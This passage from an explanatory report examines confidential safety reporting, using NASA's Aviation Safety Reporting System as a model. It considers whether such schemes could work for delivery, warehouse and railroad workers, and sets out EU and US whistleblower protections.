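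Goyal also said that riders didn't see a countdown. Customers' ratings or bonuses for completing more orders could still pressure them. An investigator would need delivery times, incentive rules and accident records from before and after January to find out whether the strikes made riding safer. Removing the promise may have helped by making customers more patient, but the public announcements don't show that any company changed how it assigned orders or paid riders.

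### How aviation collects reports of mistakes

For half a century, aviation has encouraged people to report problems confidentially, without the publicity of a strike. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

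The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. The Aviation Safety Reporting System now works as follows:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker describes what happened and puts their name and contact details on a separate part of the form.
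2. Specialists at NASA read the report. They send information about accidents and crimes to the authorities, and those reports lose their confidentiality.
3. If the specialists need more detail, they can call the reporter.
4. NASA returns the identifying part to the reporter as proof of filing, and removes names and other identifying details from the rest.
5. Staff code the report and add it to a public database. If it reveals a hazard, NASA can alert the FAA or others who might fix it.

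The FAA can't use the reports to punish people, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, such as radar, it can still record the violation. But it won't fine the person or suspend their license if they filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and the FAA hasn't found them in violation during the previous five years.

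NASA has received more than two million reports this way. People can use them to find hazards nobody had thought to count, but not to measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report and a ten-day deadline for immunity particularly encourages reports of legal violations.

### Would it work in a warehouse?

Most of the workarounds in the earlier cases would fail the FAA's test because they were deliberate. Unlike a pilot who misreads an altitude, a van driver who logs out of a safety app at 11 a.m. does so knowingly, even if a dispatcher gave the order. A workplace version would have to protect some deliberate acts that workers commit under pressure, while excluding theft, violence and serious danger to others. That line would be hard to draw, and a scheme that protected too few deliberate acts would mostly receive reports of accidents, such as dropped boxes.

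The bigger difference is that a delivery company may profit from a fault. An airline loses heavily from a crash, and its pilots may die in it, so both usually want to remove a hazard once they know about it. Suppose a 25-minute time limit earns a delivery company $200,000 a year more than a 30-minute one, and the extra crashes cost $500,000 a year, of which the company pays only $50,000. The company then gains $150,000 a year by ignoring every report.

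Sending the reports to a regulator could reduce the fine needed to make it worthwhile for the company to change the limit. If the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering the problem in a given year, the fine has to exceed $3 million. If reports raise the chance to 40%, it only has to exceed $375,000. A single fine of about $16,000, the most OSHA could impose for a serious violation, would be too small even if discovery were certain, so confidential reporting can't replace adequate penalties.

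American railroads offer a closer test than airlines, because railroad safety rules often slow profitable work. Railroads have a similar confidential system for reporting near misses, also with NASA's help, but each railroad can choose whether to join. After a Norfolk Southern train carrying chemicals derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the largest freight railroads promised to take part. Talks then stalled, partly over whether the railroads could still discipline some workers who reported their own violations. In early 2024 Norfolk Southern began a trial with about 1,000 employees.

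The railroads were reasonably concerned that a worker could break the same rule repeatedly and file a report each time. The FAA's five-year condition is one way to deal with that. But a worker who keeps breaking a rule because the schedule leaves no alternative would lose protection just when the pattern had become informative. Reviewers should check whether other people on the same schedule break the same rule before they treat the repetition as abuse.

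NASA can also hide who wrote a report more easily. Thousands of pilots may fly the same approach, whereas a depot might have 12 drivers and only one on a particular route. A confidential system for workplaces would have to combine reports from several depots or hold some back until more people had described the same problem, and either method would delay the warning.

### Whistleblowers and exposed workarounds

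Whistleblower laws protect people who can't stay anonymous. A 2019 EU directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal channel for reporting certain breaches of EU law. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and say within three months what they have done about it. The directive covers self-employed people too. If a company punishes someone after a report, it must prove it had another reason. Confidentiality agreements can't take these rights away, which matters to content moderators.

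Protection depends on what the worker reports. The EU's list of covered areas includes data protection and transport safety, and the AI Act adds breaches of its own rules. Ordinary workplace safety is not on the list, although countries can add it. A courier who reports that an app tracks people after work therefore has a stronger claim to protection than a picker who reports that the required work rate injures people. Governments have also been slow to implement the whistleblower directive. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for doing so late.

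American workers who suffer retaliation for a safety complaint can file a complaint with OSHA, but they usually have only 30 days to do so, and under federal law only the government can take the employer to court. Independent contractors, including most gig drivers, aren't covered.

These laws protect the act of reporting, but often not the conduct a worker has to admit in the report. A moderator who reveals that a four-step process makes people skip impersonations may be confessing to skipping them. A report can also hurt colleagues who rely on a workaround. If a stower tells Amazon that opening a menu screen hides a trip to the toilet, the company could change the software within a week without lowering the expected rate. Other workers would then have good reason not to report.

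A union or works council could reduce this risk by negotiating a requirement that the company review the target before it blocks the workaround. Workers can also report the target without revealing the workaround. For example, drivers can show that a route's driving and stops add up to ten and a half hours in a ten-hour shift without explaining how they finish it on time, and the company can check the total against its own records. But when drivers are already speeding with the safety app off, other road users are in danger while the two sides negotiate, so a regulator needs to know immediately.
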